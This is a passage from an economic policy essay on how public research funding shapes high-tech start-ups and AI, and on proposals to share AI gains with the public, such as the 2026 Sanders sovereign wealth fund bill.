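| Works at a brand-new high-tech firm | 0.23% | Down 0.18 percentage points |
| Is an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | Up 0.26 points |
| Works at a university | 50% | Down about 15 points |
| Publishes biomedical papers | 0.30 papers | Down 0.05 papers |

The chance of joining a brand-new high-tech firm fell by about 80% relative to its usual level. Babina and colleagues use this as their measure of founding a company, although it also counts a new firm's first employees. The fall was steepest among graduate students and junior researchers. More of the affected people started or joined ordinary new businesses, such as coffee shops.

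The 80% estimate is imprecise, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.03 percentage points to one of 0.33, which is more than the rate itself. Affected researchers were only 7% of the sample, so at the average rate they would have made roughly 30 such moves over all the years studied.

Company money explains much of the rise in patents. In fields where companies fund any research, affected researchers' private funding rose by 29%. A company that pays for university research usually signs a contract giving it rights to the results, while a federal grant leaves the researcher free to publish them or take them into a start-up. When a company owned one of the researchers' patents, it had also funded the research more than 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% if the match were random. The additional patents were cited less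 often and in a narrower range of fields. An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money*, examined the mix of funding directly and found that researchers who got a larger share of their funding from the federal government patented less.

This result suggests that patent counts can be a misleading measure of what public money achieves, because a cut in public funding can raise the number of patents while reducing open research and the number of start-ups.

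Babina and colleagues estimate that if their results held for all American university researchers, a typical cut would mean about 1,000 fewer high-tech start-ups in a year, or 2.4% of the national total. Judged by this effect alone, nearly all new high-tech companies would still be founded even after a severe loss of federal grants. The estimate doesn't count companies that outsiders build on published research.

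The study covers many fields, but its results on papers come only from biomedical research. Its closest connection to AI is its opening example. In 2004 the American government cut DARPA's budget for computer science research at universities by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million, and gave the growth of corporate funding as one reason. The study suggests that corporate money is a poor substitute for public money if the aim is open research and new companies. But much of the company money in AI comes as gifts, without contracts that restrict how the results are shared. For example, companies paid for vLLM at Berkeley, and anyone can use it. Company support may therefore do less damage to openness in AI research than in drug research.

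### Universities compared with national laboratories

In *More than an Ivory Tower* (2021), Tartari and Stern asked whether federal money at a university leads to more and better companies nearby, whoever founds them. They used business registrations in 32 American states from 1988 to 2012.

Most new businesses will never grow much, so a simple count says little about innovation. Tartari and Stern scored each firm by how closely it resembled, at its founding, earlier firms that had floated or sold for a substantial sum within six years. A firm that registers in Delaware, whose company law many investors prefer, and applies for a patent in its first year is 83 times as likely to reach that point as a firm that does neither. A firm named after one of its managers is 69% less likely to than other firms. The average chance is about 1 in 1,400. The chances of all the new firms in an area add up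 to the number of successes one would expect there:

expected successes = number of new firms × their average chance of success

In an invented example, one success would be expected among 1,400 ordinary new firms in a town, and two among 100 new firms in a university district, where each firm has a 1 in 50 chance.

Areas around universities do far better on this measure, but they also tend to be richer and more urban. Tartari and Stern therefore studied changes over time within each area. The average university in their data received about $77 million a year in federal research money, and the amount typically differed by about $38 million from what its own average and the national trend would predict. They assumed these differences depended on which professors won grants, not on how local start-ups were doing.

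Tartari and Stern estimate that doubling a university's federal research money raises expected successes within five miles by 23%. Federal money for purposes other than research led to more new firms but fewer expected successes, probably because it brought customers for shops and services rather than ideas. Money for national laboratories had a similar pattern, with a small negative effect on expected successes. They suggest that these laboratories are more closed than universities and have no students to carry knowledge out. Consistent with this, areas where more students graduated in the natural sciences later had more promising start-ups.

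The result for laboratories may not apply well to AI. National laboratories such as Argonne run supercomputers for researchers all over the country, so a study of effects within five miles will miss most of that benefit.

Tartari and Stern estimate that an additional $1.56 million of federal research money produces one successful company, but this can't be right as a general rule. At that rate, the average university's $77 million would produce 49 successes a year. The data imply only about 460 a year across all 15,950 areas, so ten average universities would account for all of them. Tartari and Stern caution that they measure the effect of funding ideas good enough to win a grant, not of giving out money at random, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. Their 23% figure is much easier to believe.

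When Tartari and Stern added companies' funding of universities to the calculation, the effect of federal research money was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They give this little weight because companies often fund a university precisely to build up local industry. That is a reasonable defence, but their result still depends on leaving out a source of money that is correlated with federal grants.

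### Applicants who just missed

Howell's study of small energy firms compared grant winners with firms that had narrowly missed out. She reports that a first award made venture capital much more likely, and that its effects were stronger for firms that had more difficulty raising money. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, she adds that first awards did not crowd out private capital on average.

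According to the summary, the larger second awards probably achieved so little because almost 40% of the first winners never applied for one, and those that did tended to be the weaker firms. If the best firms no longer need a grant, a larger one will mostly go to companies that investors have already turned down.

Santoleri and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for a European Union scheme that covers many industries and countries. Grants improved a wide range of results for the winning firms. Some applicants received only an official stamp of quality, without money, and did no better than others. This supports Howell's view that firms benefit from the money, not from the government's approval.

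Neither study is about AI, and energy is an unusual field. Cohen and colleagues (2026), in an overview of American small-business grants, describe the Department of Energy's programme as working where private markets are thin, technical uncertainty is high and development takes a long time. AI start-ups have had eager investors for years, so a grant is less likely to decide whether one survives. These grants also go to firms that already exist, so studying them can show whether public money helps a young company, but not whether the company depended on earlier university research.

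The medical evidence deals with that earlier stage. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a quirk in the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health. Committees review applications, and the institutes largely fund them by their rank within a committee until the money runs out. One of two equally good proposals can therefore go unfunded because it was ranked against stronger applications or went to an institute with less money. As a result, some research areas get more funding than others of similar quality, more or less by chance.

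Azoulay and colleagues found that an additional $10 million in public funding for medical research led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. Because the figure is net, it is good evidence that the research leads to inventions that companies would not otherwise have patented. Babina and colleagues found that patents rose after funding cuts, but the two findings are compatible because Babina and colleagues counted patents by the university researchers themselves, while Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by companies that built on the research.

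The number can't be carried over to AI, where many valuable discoveries never become patents.

### Evidence on AI itself

The most closely related study is *Exploring the Regional Spillover Effects of University AI Research*, a paper from a seminar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school. It counts papers by university researchers at 14 leading AI conferences and compares American metropolitan areas using Crunchbase data on start-ups. Areas whose universities published more AI research had more new AI start-ups, and those start-ups did better at raising venture capital. Theoretical research and highly influential research had stronger effects on start-up creation than applied research did. Interdisciplinary research also seemed more useful.

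The advantage of theory fits Nelson's argument that basic research has uses in many fields. But the seminar summary does not give the size of any of these effects, and the study measures research, not public money, so a paper from Stanford counts the same whether the Navy or Google paid for it. It is also very hard to isolate the universities' contribution in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, which have strong universities, rich investors and large technology companies.

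D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2024), in *The Knowledge Spillover Theory of Entrepreneurship and Innovation (KSTE+I) Approach*, found that European regions with a larger stock of AI knowledge had more start-ups that patented something in their first year, but only in high-tech industries and others related to AI. This is a correlation, so it can't show whether the knowledge or the start-ups came first.

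Local comparisons miss the effect of universities on companies that their students start elsewhere. Most of the founders in Gofman and Jin's study started their companies outside the city where they had studied. If a student learns about neural networks in Pittsburgh and founds a company in San Francisco, the company counts towards California's total. If most AI founders move in this way, regional studies will understate the effect of universities on the number of companies and overstate the advantage of being near a university.

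Gofman and Jin avoid this problem by following graduates wherever they go. They found that fewer students founded AI companies after tenured professors left, and that this effect was strongest for professors of deep learning, for universities with top-ten computer science departments and for students with a master's degree or doctorate. All these students had access to free software, published papers and online courses, which evidently did not make up for the missing teachers. This is the best evidence that university training in particular affects who founds an AI company. But the study measures the effect of losing professors, most of whom left because of company salary offers rather than government budgets.

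Evgenidis and colleagues estimate that 10% more public money leads to 2.7% more AI patents in Europe and Britain, but the figure depends a good deal on the method. A simple comparison gives only about 0.5%, and the estimate fell to between 1.8% and 2.1% after they allowed for each region's AI patents in the previous year. The effect was close to zero, or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, until about 2014, and was clear only from 2015.

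The timing is surprising because Iori and colleagues found that the advantage of publicly funded AI patents faded as the field matured. Both findings can be true, since European public money may have produced more patents in recent years even though each had less influence on later inventions.

A more serious doubt is that Evgenidis and colleagues may have counted too many patents as AI. They trained a program on 2,064 patents they had labelled by hand, and it classified about 15% of all European patents from 2003 to 2021 as AI. The words that helped it most included "method", "data" and "image". Many of the patents it classified as AI probably cover ordinary electronics and software, so the 2.7% may apply to digital technology in general.

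None of these studies follows a change in public spending on AI research through to the founding of AI companies. They cover separate parts of that path, some of them in medicine and energy rather than AI, so any conclusion about the whole path depends on combining them.

### The American cuts of 2025

The American government began to freeze and cancel large numbers of research grants in 2025. The effects may eventually provide a better test, but the figures that circulated that year were forecasts. Harvard Gazette (2025), published by a university that was suing the government at the time, reported a projection by economists at American University that even a quarter of the threatened cuts would shrink the economy by 3.8% over the coming years. Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, quoted an estimate that cuts to the National Institutes of Health would cause future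 health losses worth $8 trillion. Neither forecast is about AI, and both rest on past relationships between research spending and its results.

The effect of the cuts on start-ups will take time to appear. In the study by Babina and colleagues, patents began to rise in the second year after a cut, and the fall in start-ups kept growing for several years. On that timetable, little would show in company records before 2027. Private investment also rose enormously in the same period because of the AI boom, which will make any simple comparison of the years before and after the cuts misleading.

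The government withdrew money from some universities over political disputes unrelated to the quality of their laboratories. To estimate the effects of the cuts, economists could compare students and staff in those laboratories with similar people elsewhere. Courts restored some of the money, as at Harvard, so the comparison would partly measure the effect of disruption and uncertainty rather than a lasting loss. Based on the earlier study, one would expect fewer graduate students to join new high-tech firms and corporate sponsors to own more patents.

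### Mazzucato and her critics

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued that the usual case for public research funding is too modest because it treats governments as filling gaps left by private firms, when they are the investors who go first. Her argument depends on the difference between risk and uncertainty. Investors can estimate the odds when they face a risk, but nobody knows the odds for a truly new technology, so private investors who want their money back within a few years stay away. In her account, public agencies pay for the uncertain early stage, sometimes for decades, and venture capitalists invest once the technology looks like a business.

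Her best-known example is the iPhone. She traces the internet, satellite positioning, the touchscreen and Siri to public programmes, most of them American and many military. She also points to the NSF grant behind Google's search method. She concludes that Apple's and Google's investors came in late and took most of the reward. Whether the state took the early risks and whether the public should therefore have a share of the reward are separate questions.

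Alberto Mingardi, who directs an Italian free-market think tank, objected in the Cato Journal in 2015 that Mariana Mazzucato had selected successes. He argued that governments fund so much that anyone who traces a famous product back to its origins will find public money somewhere, and that this kind of history leaves out the failures. He and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey took the criticism further in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that entrepreneurs notice what customers might want and lose money when they guess wrong, whereas the officials who paid for early computer networks had no such aim and took no such risk. In their view, most progress comes from very many people trying things out in the market, and an invention is worth little until someone has tried it there.

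In the objection that Nelson answered, Terence Kealey argues that public money largely replaces private money. He argues that Britain during the Industrial Revolution and the United States before the Second World War grew rich with little government science. He also questions Arrow's claim that knowledge is free to copy, because a firm needs scientists working in the same area to understand another firm's discovery. Firms therefore have a reason to pay for some research of their own, since they need it to benefit from everyone else's.

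Mazzucato accepts that governments often fail, but replies that all investors in new technology do. A venture capital fund also loses money on most of its companies, and people judge it by the whole portfolio. To the objection that public spending crowds out private investment, she answers that companies invest when they see an opportunity, and public programmes created many of the opportunities. She also argues that agencies such as DARPA did much more than provide money, because they set goals and brought researchers and companies together.

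The history of AI partly supports both sides. DARPA's speech contests fit her account well, but IBM had earlier kept paying for speech recognition when DARPA stopped, and Siri used little of the research that DARPA had paid for. The point about portfolios is fair, but testing it requires counting all the investments, including those like the Strategic Computing Program, and her book argues mainly from individual cases.

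Causal studies are more useful than the history for judging crowding out. Babina and colleagues found that after a cut reduced researchers' federal grants by 28%, their total funding fell by 14%. Federal grants had made up about 80% of their money, so without any replacement the total would have fallen by about 22%. Other funders therefore replaced a little over a third of the loss. Kealey is right that private money steps in, but in this case it replaced only part of the loss and paid for a different kind of work. Howell found no crowding out among the energy firms with first awards.

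Crowding out can also happen through wages. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that when the supply of scientists is limited, much of an increase in public research money ends up as higher pay for the same people. This could well apply to AI, where researchers take years to train and companies compete fiercely for the best ones. A government that doubled its AI grants in a single year might mainly hire people away from other useful research.

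### What it is worth to have a technology sooner

For most ideas in AI, it is more realistic to ask how much later they would have come without the state than whether they would exist at all, which is the question Kealey and Mazzucato tend to argue about. Several people found back-propagation independently, and other groups were close to developing attention and latent diffusion.

A short calculation shows what a delay costs. Suppose a technology is worth V to everyone on the day it arrives. People value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, and the discount rate r measures how much less for each year. If the technology arrives d years late, its value today is only V × e^(−rd), where e is about 2.718. The gain from a grant that prevents the delay is the difference:

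gain ≈ V − V × e^(−rd) = V(1 − e^(−rd))

For an invented technology worth $10 billion, the gains are as follows.

| Discount rate | 2 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.58 billion | $2.59 billion |
| 5% | $0.95 billion | $3.93 billion |
| 7% | $1.31 billion | $5.03 billion |

At a discount rate of 5%, bringing the technology forward by two years is worth about 10% of its value, and bringing it forward by ten years is worth 39%. If a grant brought a $10 billion technology forward by two years, the gain would be about $950 million. Crediting the grant with the full $10 billion because the company "would not exist" without it would overstate the gain about tenfold. Although the technology would have arrived anyway, $950 million would pay for 190 grants of $5 million, so the programme would break even if only one grant in 190 had this effect.

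Delays can also add up. If a technology needs ten discoveries in a row and each would have taken a year longer without public money, the technology arrives ten years later. A single grant is then worth about 5% of V, and the grants together are worth 39%.

The formula assumes that a late technology brings the same benefits, only later. This is often untrue in AI, where better methods soon replace existing ones. Suppose a technique would be useful for five years, until a successor arrives on a fixed date. A two-year delay then removes two of those five years, or 40% of the value, instead of 10%. FlashAttention may be an example. It saved companies a great deal of computing while it was the fastest method available, and much of that saving would have been lost for good if it had come two years later.

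The value of the other work that the grant's researchers would have done must also be subtracted from the gain. If a company would have made the same discovery, public funding freed its researchers for other work, which adds something back. The company might also have kept the method secret, which would make the publicly funded discovery worth more even if both came on the same day.

The delay is the hardest number to estimate, and it varies a lot from case to case. For back-propagation it was probably a year or two. Without the Protein Data Bank, the delay to AlphaFold 2 would probably have been longer, because scientists had been depositing structures there for nearly fifty years when DeepMind trained the model. A company that started in 2015 with enough money for 10,000 structures would still have needed to find people and equipment for experiments that can each take months or years. Ten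 years seems a cautious guess for that delay, and at a 5% annual discount rate it would make the archive responsible for about two fifths of AlphaFold's eventual value.

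## Who gains from AI, and what public funding implies

Even if public research made parts of AI possible years earlier, that doesn't settle who should benefit. The benefits now go to shareholders, well-paid staff, users and governments, in proportions nobody has measured exactly.

### Where the gains go

Shareholders' gains are the easiest to see. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion earlier in the year, according to a June article by the Associated Press (2026). The sale covered only about 5% of the company, so nearly all of the increase went to existing shareholders, such as the founders, the staff, Amazon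 and Google.

Anthropic's earlier investors included state funds from Singapore and Qatar and the pension plan of Ontario's teachers. Canadian public agencies supported Hinton's research and the invention of the attention mechanism, but the teachers will profit from Anthropic because their plan bought shares.

In the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that 38% of American families have no money in the stock market. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of households own roughly 90% of the shares that households hold. Savers with ordinary pension funds can now own a little of Anthropic, but most could not buy in until it was already one of the most valuable companies in the world.

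The best-paid staff also gain a lot. Even before ChatGPT's release, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry were earning nearly $2 million a year.

Users gain whenever a service is worth more to them than they pay for it, a difference economists call consumer surplus. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or roughly $97 billion a year across 82 million adult users, far more than the companies were earning from them. The sum is rough because people are not very good at answering such questions, but it fits older evidence. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948 and most of the rest had gone to consumers. AI companies may keep more than that if only a few of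 them can afford to train the best models.

Governments tax these gains, but some of the tax arrives late or not at all. Staff pay income tax on their salaries and on most of the shares they receive. The federal government taxes company profits at 21%, but many AI companies don't yet make a profit, and since 2025 American firms have again been able to deduct domestic research spending immediately. Investors owe tax on a rise in the share price only when they sell. If they die still holding the shares, usually no one pays income tax on that gain.

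The gains are also concentrated in a few places. In 2021 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that about a quarter of America's AI conference papers, patents and companies came from the San Francisco Bay Area. Gofman and Jin found that founders often leave the city where they studied. As a result, a state that pays to train a founder often loses the jobs and tax revenue to other places.

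### Sharing the risk and the reward

The best-known argument that public funding gives the public a claim on these gains comes from William Lazonick and Mariana Mazzucato, in *The Risk-Reward Nexus in the Innovation-Inequality Relationship* (2013). They start from the usual defence of profit, which is that it rewards shareholders for taking a risk. Workers receive an agreed wage and lenders agreed interest, while shareholders get whatever is left, which may be nothing.

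Lazonick and Mazzucato reply that taxpayers and workers take risks too. Taxpayers fund research that may fail, and workers put years of effort into companies that may never succeed. New technology also builds on decades of earlier work, so investors who arrive shortly before a company goes public can take a reward far larger than their share of the risk. Lazonick and Mazzucato conclude that those who share the risk should share the reward, and that innovation increases inequality when rewards are not shared this way.

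Their account of late investors fits Isomorphic Labs well, because its drug research builds on nearly fifty years of deposits in the Protein Data Bank.

Taking a risk doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a reward. Shareholders receive profits because they invested on terms that promised them a share. An agency that funds basic research is buying knowledge for general use, and it has received what it paid for once the research is published. The case for giving the public a share of profits is therefore strongest where a government backs a particular company, as the American government did with its grants to Intel, and weakest where a university publishes a method that anyone may use.

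Defenders can answer that taxpayers never got to negotiate, because officials and universities set the terms for them under laws such as the Bayh-Dole Act, which universities had lobbied for. This is a good reason to change the terms of future grants. Charging for past research is harder to defend, because companies used it on the understanding that it was free, and breaking that understanding would make firms wary of using public research.

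### Whether the public has already had its share

Opponents of a public claim say that taxes already repay the public, and this argument is stronger than the low tax bills of today's AI companies suggest. If a profitable company spends $100 million on a new model and deducts the whole cost from its other profits, it pays $21 million less tax, so the Treasury has in effect paid 21% of the cost. If the model then earns $300 million, the Treasury collects $63 million, or 21% of the earnings, as a non-voting partner with a 21% share would.

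That is a return on the company's own spending, not on the research that came before it. A bakery that uses no neural networks pays the same 21% tax rate. The American tax also doesn't go to the Canadians or Germans who paid for some of the methods.

Opponents also point out that the same research was free to everyone, as Brook was to both Nvidia and AMD, so it can't explain why one company became far more valuable than another. But research that every company had can still be necessary for any of them to succeed, just as neighbouring farmers with different harvests both need the same rain. So the argument leaves open how much the winners owe.

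A better version of the argument is that if every company can use a method for free, competition should push prices down until most of the benefit reaches customers. How far this has happened in AI depends on how strong the competition is. Several companies sell language models of similar quality, and many people use them for free, so users must be getting a good part of the value. But investors would hardly pay $1.75 trillion for a company unless they expected its large profits to last.

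The hardest problem is deciding how large the public's claim should be. Estimates from patents vary widely with the method, and none measures a share of the value. One could instead start from what the public spent. If the American government had spent $3 billion a year on AI research for 20 years, which is more than it really spent in most of those years, the total would be $60 billion. A generous fivefold return would be $300 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading.

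Venture capitalists who invest early do get a share of the outcome, however big it turns out to be. But they negotiate the size of that share when they invest, and no agency did so.

It is also unclear who would own the claim, since Canada, Germany and the European Union funded some of the methods in today's AI models and the United States funded others. An American fund justified by public research would be collecting partly for work that other countries' taxpayers funded, and none of the American proposals would pay those taxpayers anything.

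### The argument from collective knowledge

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the largest AI companies, mainly because they trained their models on people's books, songs, computer code and conversations, rather than because of research grants. In June 2026, his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quoted him saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created. Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*, however, attributes to him the argument that AI builds on decades of publicly funded research. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, includes scientific research in a list that starts with books and songs, but its findings do not mention who paid for that research.

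The difference matters because the two arguments imply that different people are owed something. Taxpayers paid scientists, who agreed to publish. Most writers, musicians and people posting on social media did not know that companies would train AI on their work, and no government had paid for that work. A professor's paper on attention could fall under either argument, while a novel or a recipe blog has nothing to do with research funding.

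The argument from collective knowledge has some advantages over the research argument. It doesn't depend on tracing patents or grants, it gives people who pay little tax as good a claim as anyone, and it is a better reason to pay everyone the same amount.

But Sanders combines two ideas that conflict. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he called human knowledge a public resource more valuable than oil, and also said that rich people had stolen the work of writers and artists. Using a public resource isn't theft, and if the work was stolen, the money belongs to the people who made it, not to every American equally. Some writers have already sued over the second idea. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was legal.

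The comparison with oil also has limits. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Pumping oil also depletes it, while training a model on a book leaves the book intact.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, law professors who had proposed a tax like the one in the bill, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the models would be worthless without the public's data, so the public is entitled to part of the profits. The models would also be worthless without chips, electricity or engineers. If each necessary ingredient gave its suppliers a right to the whole value, the claims would add up to several times what the company is worth. The need for the public's data can therefore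 support a claim to a share, but it can't show that the share should be 50%.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, which would halve every other shareholder's percentage. Whenever it later issued shares, for example to pay its staff, it would have to give the government the same number.

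The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund under a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put aims such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's profits. Half the votes are enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months.

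A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI work, and the tax would apply only to that part. The fund could not bail out a failing company.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The sum is right, though only just. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the United States has about 342 million people:

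$350 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020 a person

The same calculation for smaller stakes gives much smaller payments.

| Public stake | Value | 5% a year, per American |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Sanders fund | $7 trillion | $1,020 |
| Half of Anthropic, at its first-day value | $875 billion | $128 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at its first-day value | $87.5 billion | $13 |
| 2% of a company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $9 |

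The $1,000 cheques would use up the whole $350 billion, but the bill also lets the money go to health care, education and housing. Any spending on those would reduce the cheques.

It is also doubtful that the fund would have $350 billion to hand out. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, the profit that companies pay to shareholders. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he also acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because half would go to other shareholders. All the companies in the S&P 500 index together paid about $630 billion in 2024. At the index's usual dividend of a little over 1% of the share price, the fund would collect about $84 billion, or $245 a person.

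The alternative is to sell shares. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell them, but the relevant clause provides only that payments shall not require a sale, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell some regularly. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 24% in 14 years. The public would then have its money but would lose much of its power over the companies, and Sanders considers that power at least as important as the money.

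Some people with savings would lose. *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (Axios, 2026) asks whether the tax would take from the same average Americans it is supposed to help, because pension funds own shares in these companies. The fund would be worth about $20,500 per American, and shareholders would lose half of what they hold. A single person would therefore come out ahead unless they owned more than about $41,000 of AI shares, and a family of four unless it owned more than about $164,000. These figures generously assume that the companies' total value would stay the same. If it did, most people would gain, especially the 38% of families who own no shares, and the largest losses would fall on the richest shareholders and on foreign ones.

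Sanders says that if AI shares crashed, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would have put in no money to lose, but a crash would still cut the payments to a half or a quarter, and by then families and public services might depend on them.

### Objections to public ownership

DeHaven argues that the government could not stay neutral if it owned AI companies, because it also regulates them, buys from them and can sue them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share this worry, although they support the senator's aims. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they predict that a government that owned half of Nvidia would push for chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change.

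The bill lets the fund's directors put public safety ahead of profit. Its defenders could cite that clause, but it may not be enough, because voters who had come to expect $1,000 a year would punish a government that let the payment shrink.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that a government in control of AI could use it to watch citizens and rewrite history (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Public ownership could make AI companies too useful to the state in this way, and also make the state too friendly to the companies, as Schneier fears.

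The practical objections concern the bill's deadline, its sales threshold and its reach abroad. Amazon and Microsoft use the same data centres for AI and for other services, so separating the two within 90 days looks nearly impossible. A start-up would owe nothing with $199 million of AI sales but half its shares with $201 million. Investors would know this from the start and pay less for shares in any young AI company. The Center Square quotes analysts who expect companies to move abroad. The bill would still tax a firm that moved if its managers or most of its shareholders stayed the same, but it could do little about a company founded in Toronto or London.

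Opponents would probably also challenge the tax in court as a seizure of property without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. However, that tax did not give Maryland voting rights or half of a company.

The public-funding argument gives the bill very little support, because a law designed to recover a return on research would need to be quite different. The bill would tax a company because of its AI sales, and the company would owe half its shares whether it had relied on public research heavily, slightly or not at all.

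### The administration's smaller version

President Trump likes the idea of a public stake but wants companies to offer it voluntarily. In June 2026 he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People in the industry had discussed stakes between 1% and 5%. Trump's reasons concern public opinion, not who paid for the research.

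Vice President JD Vance opposes yearly cheques. In an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, he said that handing out cash makes the poor dependent on the rich. He prefers what he calls "pre-distribution", which gives ordinary people some ownership or bargaining power before the profits arrive. The administration's savings accounts for children, which give each newborn $1,000 in American shares, follow a similar idea.

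OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting a government stake since early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company might give the government a 5% stake and hoped other laboratories would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that talks were at a very early stage and that the deal would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

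OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its strongest models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a move to win favour. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary stakes a form of bribery. They also point out that a later administration could cancel a private contract, while a tax passed by Congress would apply to every company and be harder to undo. The administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), but nobody has yet set up a fund to share them with the public.

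The November 2026 elections improved the prospects of AI legislation in general more than those of this bill. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the Senate did not pass it before the elections. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Trump could still veto a new bill, and his comments suggest that he might sign something closer to 5% than to 50%.

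### Other ways to share the gains

Governments could put conditions on future grants instead of taxing past success. Israel's innovation agency gives companies grants that they repay through royalties, usually 3% to 5% of sales, and a company whose project fails owes nothing. Governments could also ask for shares. If an agency made 1,000 awards of $150,000 to AI start-ups and took a 1% stake in each company, four more funding rounds like those in the earlier example would shrink each stake to about 0.4%. If one of the companies became as valuable as Databricks, at $190 billion, that stake alone would be worth about $780 million, five times the cost of all the awards.

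A future company as successful as Databricks might refuse the terms, because strong companies can usually raise private money. The agency could then end up with shares mostly in weak ones. Conditions on awards would also miss most of the ways research reaches AI companies, since a firm can read a paper or hire a graduate without receiving an award. They suit direct support for companies, such as free time on a public supercomputer, much better than they suit university research.

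Taxes avoid these problems because nobody has to prove who used what. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on data centres' energy use, and Schneier and his co-author support either that or a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

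A tax on energy or tokens makes AI more expensive for everyone who uses it and also falls on companies that are still losing money. A tax on profits or capital gains is due only after somebody has made money, so it better fits the idea of sharing a reward. But the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that one more percentage point of corporate tax would raise about $136 billion over ten years. Raising $350 billion a year to match Sanders's fund would take about 26 more points, even if companies did nothing to avoid them.

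Governments could also provide AI themselves. Schneier and his co-author want public models to compete with private ones, so that companies have to match them on price or openness. Their example is Apertus, a language model Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer. They admit that it performs well below the leading commercial models, and closing the gap would cost far more than any public programme now spends. A public model could still be useful in schools, courts or hospitals, where people may care more about how it was trained than whether it is the best available. Free computing for start-ups spreads the gains less widely, because the start-ups' owners keep them unless the state takes a share.

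The simplest option is to spend more on research and ask for nothing back. The high estimated returns on non-defence public research support this, and so does Arrow's point that knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it. But free research most helps those who can best exploit it, and in AI those are the companies with the most computers. More grants would increase the total gains without changing who gets them, so a government that objects to the present distribution would still need taxes or some form of public ownership.
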